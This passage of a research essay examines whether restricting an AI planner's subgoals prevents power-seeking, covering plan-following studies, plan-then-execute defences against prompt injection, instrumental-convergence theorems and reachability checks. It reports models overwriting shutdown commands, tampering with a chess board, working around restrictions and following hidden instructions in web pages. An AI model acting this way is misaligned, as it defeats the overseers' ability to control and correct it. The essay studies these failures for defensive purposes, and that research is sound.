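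The models kept especially few of the plans with nested subgoals. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 kept 11% of them, Qwen3.6 5% and Gemma 4 1%, while all three kept 30% to 50% of plans that were a simple sequence. The nested plans were about twice as long, which probably explains much of the difference.

All these rates are rough, because people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and disagreed about 29 of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The checker's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other, so it agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other.

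The departures were failures to follow a plan, not attempts to gain power. In one ALFWorld run, the agent planned to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. It found and heated the tomato, then repeatedly opened, closed and examined the microwave, and the record ends before it reached the garbage can. The simulated kitchen has no money for an agent to collect or off switch for it to disable. The study does show that an executor may or may not follow a plan in its prompt.

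### Work that the plan left out

For safety, the extra actions that the checker ignored matter more than the skipped steps. An executor that skips "wipe the table" leaves the table dirty, but one that adds steps can introduce subgoals that the designers withheld from the planner.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) did count additions. They examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent on reported bugs, using four language models and eight versions of the agent's instructions. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and test the patch.

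In one version, the researchers deleted the reproduction phase. This resembles removing an entry from an approved list, since the instructions no longer mentioned the phase but didn't forbid it. Two of the models, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, often wrote the test anyway. The researchers scored such additions with a measure they call plan phase fidelity:

fidelity = kinds of phase in the plan / kinds of phase in the plan or the run

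With three phases left in the plan, a run scores 3/4 if it adds one other kind of phase and 3/6 if it adds three. GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.75 and Devstral-small about 0.55. Some of the added phases were of another kind, such as running the project's existing tests, which these two models often did without instructions.

The other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, almost never added a phase. But they also tended to skip reproduction when they had no plan, so the deletion removed a phase they were already inclined to skip. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on working habits from their training, and that a plan has the most influence where it agrees with those habits. Deleting a subgoal from the planner's vocabulary may therefore have the least effect on an executor that has its own reasons to pursue that subgoal, which is the case where designers most need the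 restriction.

Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps helped somewhat. DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, the other three models followed it about as well as before, and all four fixed more bugs. The reminders kept the agents from drifting into side tasks such as exploring unrelated folders.

These additions are evidence that an executor can have aims that its plan doesn't contain. They are no more evidence of power-seeking than the tomato was, since reproducing a bug before fixing it is good practice. Blocking an executor's route to an aim also doesn't necessarily stop it from pursuing that aim. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

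### Software that enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also tested agents whose software enforces the structure of the plan. The model first declares one of four ways of planning, and a fixed rule passes the task to a matching executor:

- The predefined executor follows one complete plan and never changes it, even if a step fails.
- The sequential executor carries out a step, looks at the result and may revise the rest.
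- The hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals and hands the pieces to separate workers.
- The search executor writes several rival plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a judge model pick the best run.

To compare the executors, the researchers also ran each one on every task, regardless of what the model would have declared. The table gives DeepSeek-V4's success rates.

| Benchmark | Plan as advice | Predefined | Hierarchical | Search |
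|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% | 56% | 84% | 92% |
| Mind2Web | 4% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 37% | 44% | 40% |
| WebArena | 47% | 37% | 54% | 58% |

Enforcing a plan's structure therefore need not reduce capability, and on ALFWorld it raised success from 48% to 92%. That figure overstates the benefit, though, because the search executor had three or four attempts at each task and the simulator reset the home between them. A real robot can't undo damage such as a broken vase before trying another plan. Extra attempts explain only part of the gain, since three ordinary ReAct runs with the same judge succeeded 53% of the time, and the hierarchical executor reached 84% without any resets.

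A safety team would probably prefer the predefined executor, because people can read its one plan in advance. It raised DeepSeek-V4's score on ALFWorld by eight percentage points and lowered its score on WebArena by ten.

Enforcement guarantees only that the software hands out the steps in the declared order, not that the agent finishes them. On ALFWorld, the hierarchical executor completed every step of its plan in only 30–41% of tasks, depending on the model. The guarantee also doesn't cover what a worker does between receiving a step and reporting back. Oota and colleagues didn't run their checker on the enforced plans, because the software's log already shows the order of the steps. But that log would look the same whether a worker had only fetched the sales figures or had also saved a copy of the database password.

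### Checking the plan before anything runs

A fixed plan allows people or software to check every step before the agent acts. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend this design, called plan-then-execute, mainly as a defence against prompt injection. In that attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. The design works in three stages:

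1. The planner turns the request into a complete list of steps, often naming the tool for each, before the agent has read anything from outside.
2. A verifier checks the list. It can be a person, a second language model or a program that applies fixed rules. This stage is optional, but it catches bad steps while they are still only text.
3. The executor carries out the steps in order and can't change the list.

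Suppose the steps are to find a company's latest report online and to email a summary to the chief executive. If the web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to a stranger, the agent won't follow it because the plan has no such step. An attacker can still put a malicious link in the report, and the agent may include it in the email, because the design protects the choice of steps but not the information passed between them.

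How far checking the plan protects against power-seeking depends on the executor. Del Rosario and colleagues use "plan-then-execute" for a wide range of systems. In the simplest, a short program reads each step and calls the matching function. Nothing below the planner makes choices, so a check on the plan covers the agent's choices as fully as it would for a robot with a walking policy. In the most elaborate, the executor is itself a ReAct agent that receives each step as an objective and works out how to achieve it. A verifier who approves the step "prepare the monthly sales report" therefore doesn't see how the executor will prepare it.

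Designers can limit the executor's means by giving it only the tools that the current step requires. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to add up costs and then email the total. During the addition, the executor has a calculator but cannot send email, whatever it has read or decided to do. This restricts H directly, which no limit on the planner's output can do, but it restricts H very little when a step needs a broad tool such as a command line. Taking a tool away at the end of the step also doesn't undo what the executor did with it, so a copied password or a new user account would remain.

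The design is less flexible when the world changes partway through a plan. Suppose the household robot's approved plan is to take the blue plate from the table and put it in the lower rack, and someone carries the plate into the next room before the robot gets there. A simple executor either stops or goes on to the next step without a plate. Oota and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this inflexibility lowers success rates. On ALFWorld, where a plan often has to rely on a guess about where an object is, the three models succeeded 52–56% of the time with a predefined plan and 55–66% with the sequential executor, which could revise its plan. On each of the other three benchmarks, the sequential executor did better with some models and worse with others.

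Letting the planner write a new plan after a surprise restores flexibility but weakens the protection, because the planner has by then read outside material, and instructions hidden in it can influence the new plan. The verifier also has to check the new plan while the agent waits. If surprises are common, a human verifier could spend the whole day approving revisions.

Designers can avoid the delay by writing broader steps. If someone moves the blue plate, the executor can still follow "clear up the dishes" but not "take the blue plate from the table". But the broader step leaves the executor to decide which rooms to enter, which doors to open and whether it needs a key.

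## Must a goal space that is rich enough to be useful let power-seeking back in?

Critics of subgoal restriction can argue that any goal space large enough to make an agent useful also lets it combine permitted subgoals to gain money, access or protection from shutdown. If they are right, choosing the subgoals more carefully won't help.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what counts as useful. Under one demanding definition, a short proof shows that it does.

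### A goal space that is good at every task

The following derivation does not come from the literature, although it uses a simple kind of reward that appears in the examples of Turner and colleagues. Let R be a reward function that gives each state a reward between 0 and 1. Write V*(R) for the highest discounted total that an unrestricted agent can expect from its starting state, and V_G(R) for the highest total that a planner can expect if it may only output subgoals in the goal space G. Suppose that G is useful in the sense that it loses at most δ for every such reward function:

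V*(R) − V_G(R) ≤ δ

Now let X be the set of states that the designers want to exclude, such as every state in which the agent holds an administrator password. Choose the reward function that pays 1 in X and 0 everywhere else, and call it R_X. Under this reward, the agent's total is simply the discounted time it spends in X. The inequality holds for every reward function, so it holds for this one:

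V_G(R_X) ≥ V*(R_X) − δ

In words, the planner must be able to reach X and stay there almost as well as an unrestricted agent could.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and an unrestricted agent needs at least 20 steps to reach X and can then stay. Its best total is

0.99²⁰ + 0.99²¹ + 0.99²² + … = 0.99²⁰ / 0.01 ≈ 81.8

out of a possible 100. If δ = 5, the restricted planner must be able to get at least 76.8. A planner that is certain to reach X and stay there would have to arrive by step 26, only six steps later than the unrestricted agent. If it sometimes fails, it must still succeed at least 94% of the time, because even a perfect attempt earns no more than 81.8.

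If the planner can never enter X, then V_G(R_X) = 0, so by the same inequality δ must be at least 81.8. Therefore, no goal space can keep the planner out of X and also be nearly optimal for every reward function.

Engineers aim for goal spaces of roughly this kind. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, lists three requirements for a good abstraction, including that the agent can still represent near-optimal behaviour. Any goal space that meets the coverage condition of Nachum and colleagues with a small enough ε also satisfies the premise, because their bound doesn't depend on which states are rewarded.

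### Good at which tasks?

A household robot doesn't have to be nearly optimal for every reward function, since some would reward it for breaking plates or standing in the bath all day. The result about X comes from a single reward function, which rewards the robot for being in X. The designers chose the restriction to keep the robot from doing that task well, so they want the 81.8-point loss.

Designers are more likely to want a goal space that is good for a chosen family of tasks, such as clearing up, watering plants and guarding the house. The derivation then gives no information about X unless one of those tasks rewards the robot for being there. The list of 20 lamp switches described earlier is sufficient for lighting a house, and no sequence of its entries gives the robot access to a bank account.

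A weaker result does apply to a family of tasks. For a task r in the family, let V₀(r) be the highest total available to an agent that never enters X. If

V*(r) − V₀(r) > δ

then a planner that comes within δ of the best total must enter X at least some of the time, because no agent that stays out can do that well. Suppose a robot could earn 60 over the year with the key to the supply cupboard and 40 without it. With δ = 5, the planner has to be able to reach 55, so it has to be able to get the key. If the robot could earn 57 without the key, the designers could exclude it and still have the performance they asked for.

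Both results show only that a planner can reach X, not that it will try to. A robot rewarded for clean dishes might be able to obtain an administrator password but never have a reason to. If the password would help it clean the dishes, however, it does have a reason, and a goal space of this kind won't stop it.

The original objection would therefore still be roughly right in practice if most useful tasks pass through powerful states, or if most rewards make those states attractive.

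### Subgoals that many tasks share

Many methods that let an agent discover its own subgoals search for bottlenecks, small sets of states that the agent must pass through to reach a larger region. Klissarov and colleagues give the examples of a doorway between two rooms and a key that a video-game player needs to open the other levels.

Most of these methods treat the world as a graph. Each state is a point, and a line joins two states if the agent can move from one to the other in a single step. Some methods then give each state v a betweenness score:

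b(v) = sum over pairs (s, t) of (shortest paths from s to t through v) / (all shortest paths from s to t)

Suppose a robot moves around two rooms, each a five-by-five grid of cells, with a single doorway cell between them. There are 625 ways to pick one cell from each room, and every path between the two goes through the doorway, so the doorway scores 625. The cells on either side of it score about the same, while a cell in a far corner scores less than 3. A robot that used this score would choose to practise reaching the doorway before anyone had given it a task.

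Other methods find similar subgoals by different calculations. Q-Cut divides the graph into a part containing the start and a part containing the goal so that the total probability of crossing from one to the other is as low as possible, then makes the crossing points subgoals. A method by Stolle and Precup looks for states that the agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks, which comes very close to the definition of a convergent subgoal. Turner and colleagues describe bottleneck states as convergently instrumental.

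Klissarov and colleagues explain that bottlenecks are useful across tasks because they depend on how states connect, not on which states carry reward. A goal space learned for general usefulness will therefore tend to include convergent subgoals, and deleting one is likely to make the agent worse at many tasks. For an office assistant, the equivalent of the doorway might be a login that nearly every job requires.

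A convergent subgoal isn't necessarily dangerous. A robot that passes through a doorway leaves it open for everyone else and gains no lasting advantage over the people in the house. But a robot that picks up a key can keep it and lock others out. The betweenness score doesn't distinguish these subgoals, because it depends only on paths and not on who loses control when the agent gains it. Designers could keep subgoals like the doorway and remove those like the key, but they would have to know which subgoals are which.

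The evidence also comes from simple environments. Most methods for finding bottlenecks need an explicit graph of the states, which is practical for a maze but not for an office. So the methods show that usefulness and convergence go together in mazes and simple games, and we can extend this to money or computer access only by analogy.

### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to a charge that LeCun, among others, has made, that fears of power-seeking come from imagining AI systems as human. Their theorems assume nothing about an agent's psychology. Written out in full, the rescaled average that they use to measure the power of a state s is

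Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the most that an agent with reward function R could expect from s onwards, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s already, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front does the rescaling.

For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A robot that is off and can never restart has one possible future, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. A robot that can go straight to either of two states and stay there can pick the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n such states, power is n/(n + 1), so each additional option adds less than the one before.

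The argument that most rewards favour power works by rearranging rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Give the three endings the values 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order:

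| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Survival is best in four of the six cases. Whenever death has the highest value, swapping its value with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best, so two rearrangements favour survival for every one that favours death. With 1,000 ways to end the game alive, the ratio would be 1,000 to one.

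The theorem by Turner and colleagues is more general. It compares two actions when relabelling some states turns everything the agent could do after the second action into part of what it could do after the first. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. If the first action also opens up options with no counterpart after the second, then for some reward functions, strictly more rearrangements favour the first. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future.

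These results cover optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds. Turner and Tadepalli extend them to retargetable agents, whether or not they are optimal. Retargetable roughly means that whenever the agent picks the smaller of two sets of outcomes, some rearrangement of its settings would make it pick the larger one. An agent that always walks into the ghost, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable. A useful planner is probably retargetable, since designers want to be able to give it different tasks.

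The same counting applies within a restricted goal space. Suppose an approved list lets the household robot end the evening either still running, with the kitchen in any of 50 arrangements, or switched off, with the kitchen in one particular state. If every ending has a different value, being off is best in one of every 51 ways of assigning those values to the endings. If the designers cut the 50 arrangements to five, being off is best in one of every six. Staying on is still best in most cases, though by a smaller majority. However, a restriction can limit what the robot is able to do to stay on. A robot that can only close the kitchen door has far fewer ways to stay on than one that can copy its software to another computer.

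### From useful to pursued

Several philosophers have questioned how much follows from the theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help an agent with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power.
- They will pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

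Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Arguments for existential risk need the last of the three claims, and he argues that the theorems don't establish it.

In one of his objections, he imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. If real agents would go in, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because they would value all the dream states about equally, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, including whether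 agents would avoid shutdown.

This objection seems right about the counting. A designer could add a thousand kinds of sleep mode to an approved list, and the count would then favour sleep without the robot becoming any safer. The objection is weaker against the informal argument that the theorems were meant to support, because a robot rewarded for loading dishes gets more reward when it is switched on, however many off states there are.

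Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about a particular agent from rearrangements of its values. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and nothing else at more than 2. Most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but with its actual values it chooses shutdown. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced one of them. Thorstad compares this to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but the person's desire to help isn't mere luck.

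Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which the count leaves out, but they expect that specifying one without bad incentives may still be hard. Thorstad is more optimistic because language models understand moral instructions. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a text answer is weak evidence of how an agent will act. In the simulated bank, Llama 3.1 often broke a policy that it had always upheld in its written answers.

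The disagreement affects how much a restriction is worth. If training reliably produces agents with decent values, a planner with access to X would mostly leave it alone, and the restriction would add little. But designers want a restriction for cases where training has failed, and Thorstad's reassurance doesn't apply to those cases.

### When more power can't be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the convergence argument without assuming that agents maximise a sum of rewards. At each point in a decision tree, an agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. It has more power at one point than at another if its set there contains every lottery in the other set and others as well. Tarsney proves that an agent whose goals are chosen at random, without favouring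 any outcome over another, is more likely than not to choose the point with more power.

This means that restricting a planner's goal space can give it a new convergent subgoal, which is to get the restriction loosened. Tarsney doesn't discuss this consequence. Suppose one of the permitted subgoals would lead the designers to lengthen the approved list. For example, a robot might be allowed to report that it lacks a skill it needs. With a longer list, the planner could bring about everything it could before and more. If making the report has no downside for the planner, an agent with random goals would therefore make it more often than not.

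Few real choices are so simple, because gaining some options usually means giving up others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. The proof compares two positions from which an agent can influence which of ten outcomes occurs. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, with probabilities of 3/12 and 1/12. The table shows the expected value of each position for two agents that value every outcome at either 0 or 1.

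| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can triple one outcome's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We can't tell which position gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals, because an agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants help reaching the best case.

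Tarsney concludes that convergence may be of limited use for predicting what agents will do, except when an agent could plausibly gain absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it liked. Almost every agent would want such power unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Convergence is much less predictive in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to dominate.

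This exception is an argument for using restrictions that are known to let some power-seeking through. If a goal space still allows the planner to collect keys and logins but its closure excludes anything like absolute power, the planner can't pursue the gain that would attract almost any agent. Whether it pursues the smaller gains then depends on its particular task, which the designers can examine. But the argument requires the designers to know that absolute power is outside the closure, and that would be hard to show for an agent with a command line and an email account.

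Tarsney also points out that one agent's gain in power isn't always another's loss. If a group of friends would all accept whatever pizza any one of them suggested, each of them has complete power over the order. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't defer. A household robot's access to the cupboard is therefore a problem mainly if the robot would use it against the residents' wishes. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet have a formal account of when power-seeking takes power from others.

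### Do subgoals limit themselves?

Some alignment researchers see a reason for optimism in subgoals, because an aim that is only a means to something else comes with unstated limits: the agent shouldn't damage what its other aims will need. A robot that cares only about having a clean kitchen at nine o'clock wouldn't mind if the dishwasher caught fire at ten. But if the clean kitchen is one step in keeping the household running for years, the robot has a reason to protect the dishwasher, because many later steps depend on it.

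If several robots share the work, each also has a reason to be predictable and to leave the others what they need, such as a free charging dock and a clear counter. A robot that aimed only to finish its own job might occupy both, but one that served the shared purpose would keep them available. Instrumental convergence would then lead to sharing instead of hoarding. On this view, researchers might build an agent whose highest-level aims all serve shared purposes, so that it avoided interfering with the resources that nearly everyone's plans require.

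But the limits protect only what the final goal needs. If the robot could achieve that goal better with no one near the off switch, this argument gives no reason to expect it to preserve people's access to the switch. A two-level agent can also lose the limits when the planner passes a subgoal to the controller. The planner may account for the dishwasher having to last, but nothing stops the controller from damaging it unless the goal map tracks its condition. To preserve the limits, engineers would have to pass them to the controller along with the subgoal.

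A written rule may not cover everything its designers meant to exclude. Suppose they want to exclude a set of states X, but their rule excludes a slightly different set, X′. The planner can still reach any state that is in X but not in X′, and if such states help with the task, a search for the highest total will tend to find them. For example, a rule against holding the cupboard key doesn't cover leaving the cupboard unlocked.

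Correcting the agent afterwards has a similar weakness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that simply penalising power-seeking may fail, because power often leads to useful results that earn reward. It suggests that such training could instead reward an agent for seeking power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely.

### What happened as one language model was trained

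If reward-based training creates pressure towards convergent subgoals, a model should show more signs of them as training goes on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) checked this in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training.

The model had learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions software can check, such as mathematics and coding. The researchers gave 16 copies of it the same 76 prompts, which cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. In one prompt, the model is organising a climate conference and has to say how it would handle sceptics who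 might disrupt the event, including any steps people might not notice. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or more as signs of instrumental convergence.

| Stage of training | Answers with signs of instrumental convergence |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
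| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell to less than half its starting value. Between the first copy and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing such answers and three began to. The paper's abstract and main text give slightly different p-values for this drop, but all are below 0.05. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages. The researchers didn't test the larger model in between, so they don't know whether its rate also peaked early.

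Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little reason to gather resources or resist shutdown. That would fit the argument from convergent subgoals, since a model that solves one problem at a time has no later tasks that power would help with. The result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning increases power-seeking whatever the task, but it is less informative about a planner that manages a company's accounts for a year.

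The measurements are also rough. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average and 55% at the peak. It agreed on 88% for the final model, so the low final rate is more reliable than the high early one. The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), so a model that spent more of them reasoning could look safer because its answer was cut off before it reached its plan. Above all, the models only wrote answers. They had no tools, no subgoals to choose from and nothing to gain. A model may also stop describing a strategy without losing the ability or inclination to use it.

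### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment that restricts a planner's subgoals and then measures how much power the agent gains or tries to gain. The robot studies in earlier sections restrict subgoals but measure task success or time spent in danger zones. The OLMo-3 study measures something closer to power-seeking but does not restrict subgoals.

Researchers have only indirect ways to measure power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to see whether a model evades human control or wins by illegitimate means. In one experiment, agents playing chess against a strong program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after the researchers told them they couldn't win by normal play. In another, researchers told models to shut down partway through a series of mathematics problems. The models sometimes overwrote the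 shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

Running the same tests on an agent with a list of approved subgoals would reveal little if the list had no entry for editing files. The planner would pass because it couldn't do what the tests check for. A better test would allow an indirect way to edit files and see whether the planner learns to use it.

Researchers could start with the Key-Chest grid, add a hundred chests, let the key make each one quicker to open, and give no reward for the key itself. They would then remove the key's cell from the planner's goal space. If the planner learned to choose subgoals on either side of the key, so that the controller picked it up on the way past, the agent would gain a useful resource that the goal space was supposed to exclude. Researchers could also measure how much less reward the restricted agent earns than an unrestricted one. They could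 vary the number of chests and the time the key saves to find out how valuable a resource has to be before the planner learns the detour.

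## When does a restriction hold, and what does it cost?

A restricted goal space excludes an outcome if no sequence of permitted subgoals can reach it when the agent actually carries them out. If X is the set of states the designers want to exclude, the closure (the set of all states reachable this way) must contain no state in X. A restriction that meets this condition works whatever the planner's objective is.

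To find the closure, start from the current state s₀ and repeatedly add every state that one more subgoal could lead to:

C₀ = {s₀}

Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ plus every state the agent might enter by pursuing a permitted subgoal from a state in Cₙ

The calculation ends when a round adds no new states, which must happen if the number of states is finite. The states an agent "might enter" include those on the way to the subgoal and those produced by side effects. If a controller breaks a vase on its way to the sink, the closure includes the resulting state with a broken vase. The same applies to the state in which an executor has copied a password while preparing a sales report.

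### An office agent with five subgoals

Suppose an agent that helps run an office has five approved subgoals: order parts, install a machine, open a network port, create an account, and file a report. Each makes one lasting fact true. The agent can install the machine only after it orders the parts. The designers don't want it to have a networked machine with its own account, because a copy of the agent could run there after someone shut down the original.

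There can be no parts, parts only, or parts and an installed machine. Each of the other three facts can be true or false, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible states. The agent starts with all five facts false. In the first round, it can order parts, open the port, create the account or file the report, which adds four states. The second round adds the six states in which two of those four facts are true, plus the state with only parts and an installed machine.

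| Round | New states | Total | New states with the unwanted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 19 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 23 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

The closure contains all 24 states. The unwanted combination holds in two of them, one with the report filed and one without, although no single subgoal specifies it. It first appears in round 4, so a reviewer who tried every plan of up to three subgoals would find nothing wrong.

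The designers could delete a subgoal, or they could keep all five and block only the step that would complete the combination.

| Change | Reachable states | Unsafe states | Safe states lost (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Delete "open a network port" | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Delete "install a machine" | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| Block only the completing step | 22 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting "open a network port" removes the danger, but also the ten safe states in which the port is open. Deleting "install a machine" keeps more states, but would be the worse choice for an office that needs a machine.

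The rule blocks a subgoal only when it would make the last of the three facts true. All 22 safe states remain reachable, because the agent never has to pass through the combination to reach them. The rule requires the designers to know in advance that the combination is dangerous. Deleting the port subgoal also prevents any other harm that depends on the agent opening a port, including harms that nobody has thought of.

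Blocking also makes the order of jobs matter. If the agent opens the port for one job and creates an account for another, it can never install the machine, because it can't undo either step. A planner that looks far enough ahead would avoid this, but a short-sighted one might not.

### When there are too many states to list

Each additional independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Thirty more would turn the office's 24 states into about 26 billion. An entry with a blank for text, such as "send [message] to [contact]", makes it impossible in practice to list every state.

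If facts stay true once achieved, designers can check facts instead of states. The method in *Safety is Non-Compositional* starts with the capabilities an agent already has, adds any whose requirements are met, and repeats until nothing changes. For the office agent, "networked machine with its own account" becomes a sixth fact that requires the machine, the port and the account. The first round adds four facts, the second adds the machine, and the third adds the unwanted combination. With thirty more facts, designers would check 36 facts instead of 26 billion states. If the agent can undo facts or use them up, the method is conservative, because it may report combinations that the agent can't achieve.

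Such combinations are common in ordinary work. The same paper examined 900 public benchmark records of agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results together.

Designers can also shrink the calculation by following only the choices that a particular planner would make. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) queries a language model for its action in each new state and adds only the states that could follow. Waiting for the model's answers took up most of the running time. The result covers only that model, and only if it chooses each action from the current state alone. The closure of an approved list, by contrast, stays the same when designers replace the planner, as long as the agent still carries out each subgoal the same way.

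Checks on a finished plan have a similar limit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a checker that handles workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. But such tools need a finite workflow written in advance, and many language-model agents write their plans as they go.

### How a correct calculation can give the wrong answer

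The closure is only as accurate as the designers' model of what each subgoal does. Suppose they delete "open a network port" and calculate that the remaining 12 states are safe. If the new machine has a wireless card that joins the office network by itself, two of those states contain a networked machine with its own account. The designers would have caught this if they had listed the wireless connection among the effects of installing the machine.

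Language models can help write these descriptions, but people have to check the results. Dantas and colleagues report that language models got the meaning right in only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations into PDDL, a formal language that describes actions by their requirements and effects. They give this figure their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single benchmark, and newer models may do better.

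Other people and systems also change the state. Suppose the designers keep all five subgoals and use the blocking rule, and the agent has an installed machine and an account. The rule stops the agent from opening the port, but a technician might open it for some other reason. To prevent this, the rule would have to keep the agent from ever having both the machine and the account, which leaves 20 reachable states instead of 22. In a real office, colleagues could do thousands of things that matter, some at the agent's request. Almost no useful list of subgoals would pass if the designers counted everything a person could do as part of the closure, but if they counted only what people are likely to do, they would be relying on a prediction about people.

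A calculation can also predict every effect correctly and still miss a kind of harm that nobody defined. For example, having an account and a filed report might together let the agent approve its own purchases. The designers might notice this if they read through a list of 12 states, but not if there are billions. If their description of the state omits who can approve purchases, even a short list won't show the problem.

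### When effects are uncertain

Real actions have unpredictable results, and a closure that included every state with any chance of occurring would often include the unwanted ones. Designers can instead set a limit on the probability of reaching X. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, calculate the worst case over every possible planner that uses only permitted actions:

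V₀(s) = 1 if s is in X, and 0 otherwise

Vₙ(s) = the largest value, over permitted actions a, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × Vₙ₋₁(s′)

Here Vₙ(s) is the highest probability any planner could have of reaching X from s within n actions. It stays at 1 once the agent is in X. For example, if each repair request carries a 1% chance that a technician leaves a port open, the chance that a planner gets an open port after ten requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

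Designers rarely know these probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from records of earlier runs. They then assume the most dangerous probabilities consistent with the records. If the records don't show what an action does in some state, they assume it could have the worst result on the designers' list of possible results. A filter then blocks actions until the worst-case probability is below the designers' limit.

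Baheri and Wei tested their filter in a simulated file system, where one kind of harm was to delete a file and then send something out. The data came from 4,000 runs by a careful agent that never did this. A simpler filter treated the recorded frequencies as exact, so it estimated the risk as zero and blocked nothing. An adversarial planner then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked 4.2% of possible state-action pairs. With it in place, the adversary never caused harm, and the careful agent still succeeded 99% of the time.

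The guarantee fails if the designers' list of possible results omits one that can happen, or if the description of the state omits a fact that affects what happens next. When the researchers removed from the description the fact that the agent had received confirmation, a statistical test detected a problem in four of the seven cases it could check. They point out that passing such a test doesn't prove a description adequate. The guarantee also has to be recalculated if the environment, the permissions or the definition of harm changes.

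### A domain with nothing outside it

A restriction plausibly holds if its subgoals can't affect anything outside a narrow domain. With the 20 lamp switches from earlier, an electrician can check that each switch connects only to a lamp, which shows that no sequence of switch flips can control anything else. A program that can only return legal chess moves is similar, because no sequence of legal moves, however long, includes an action outside the game.

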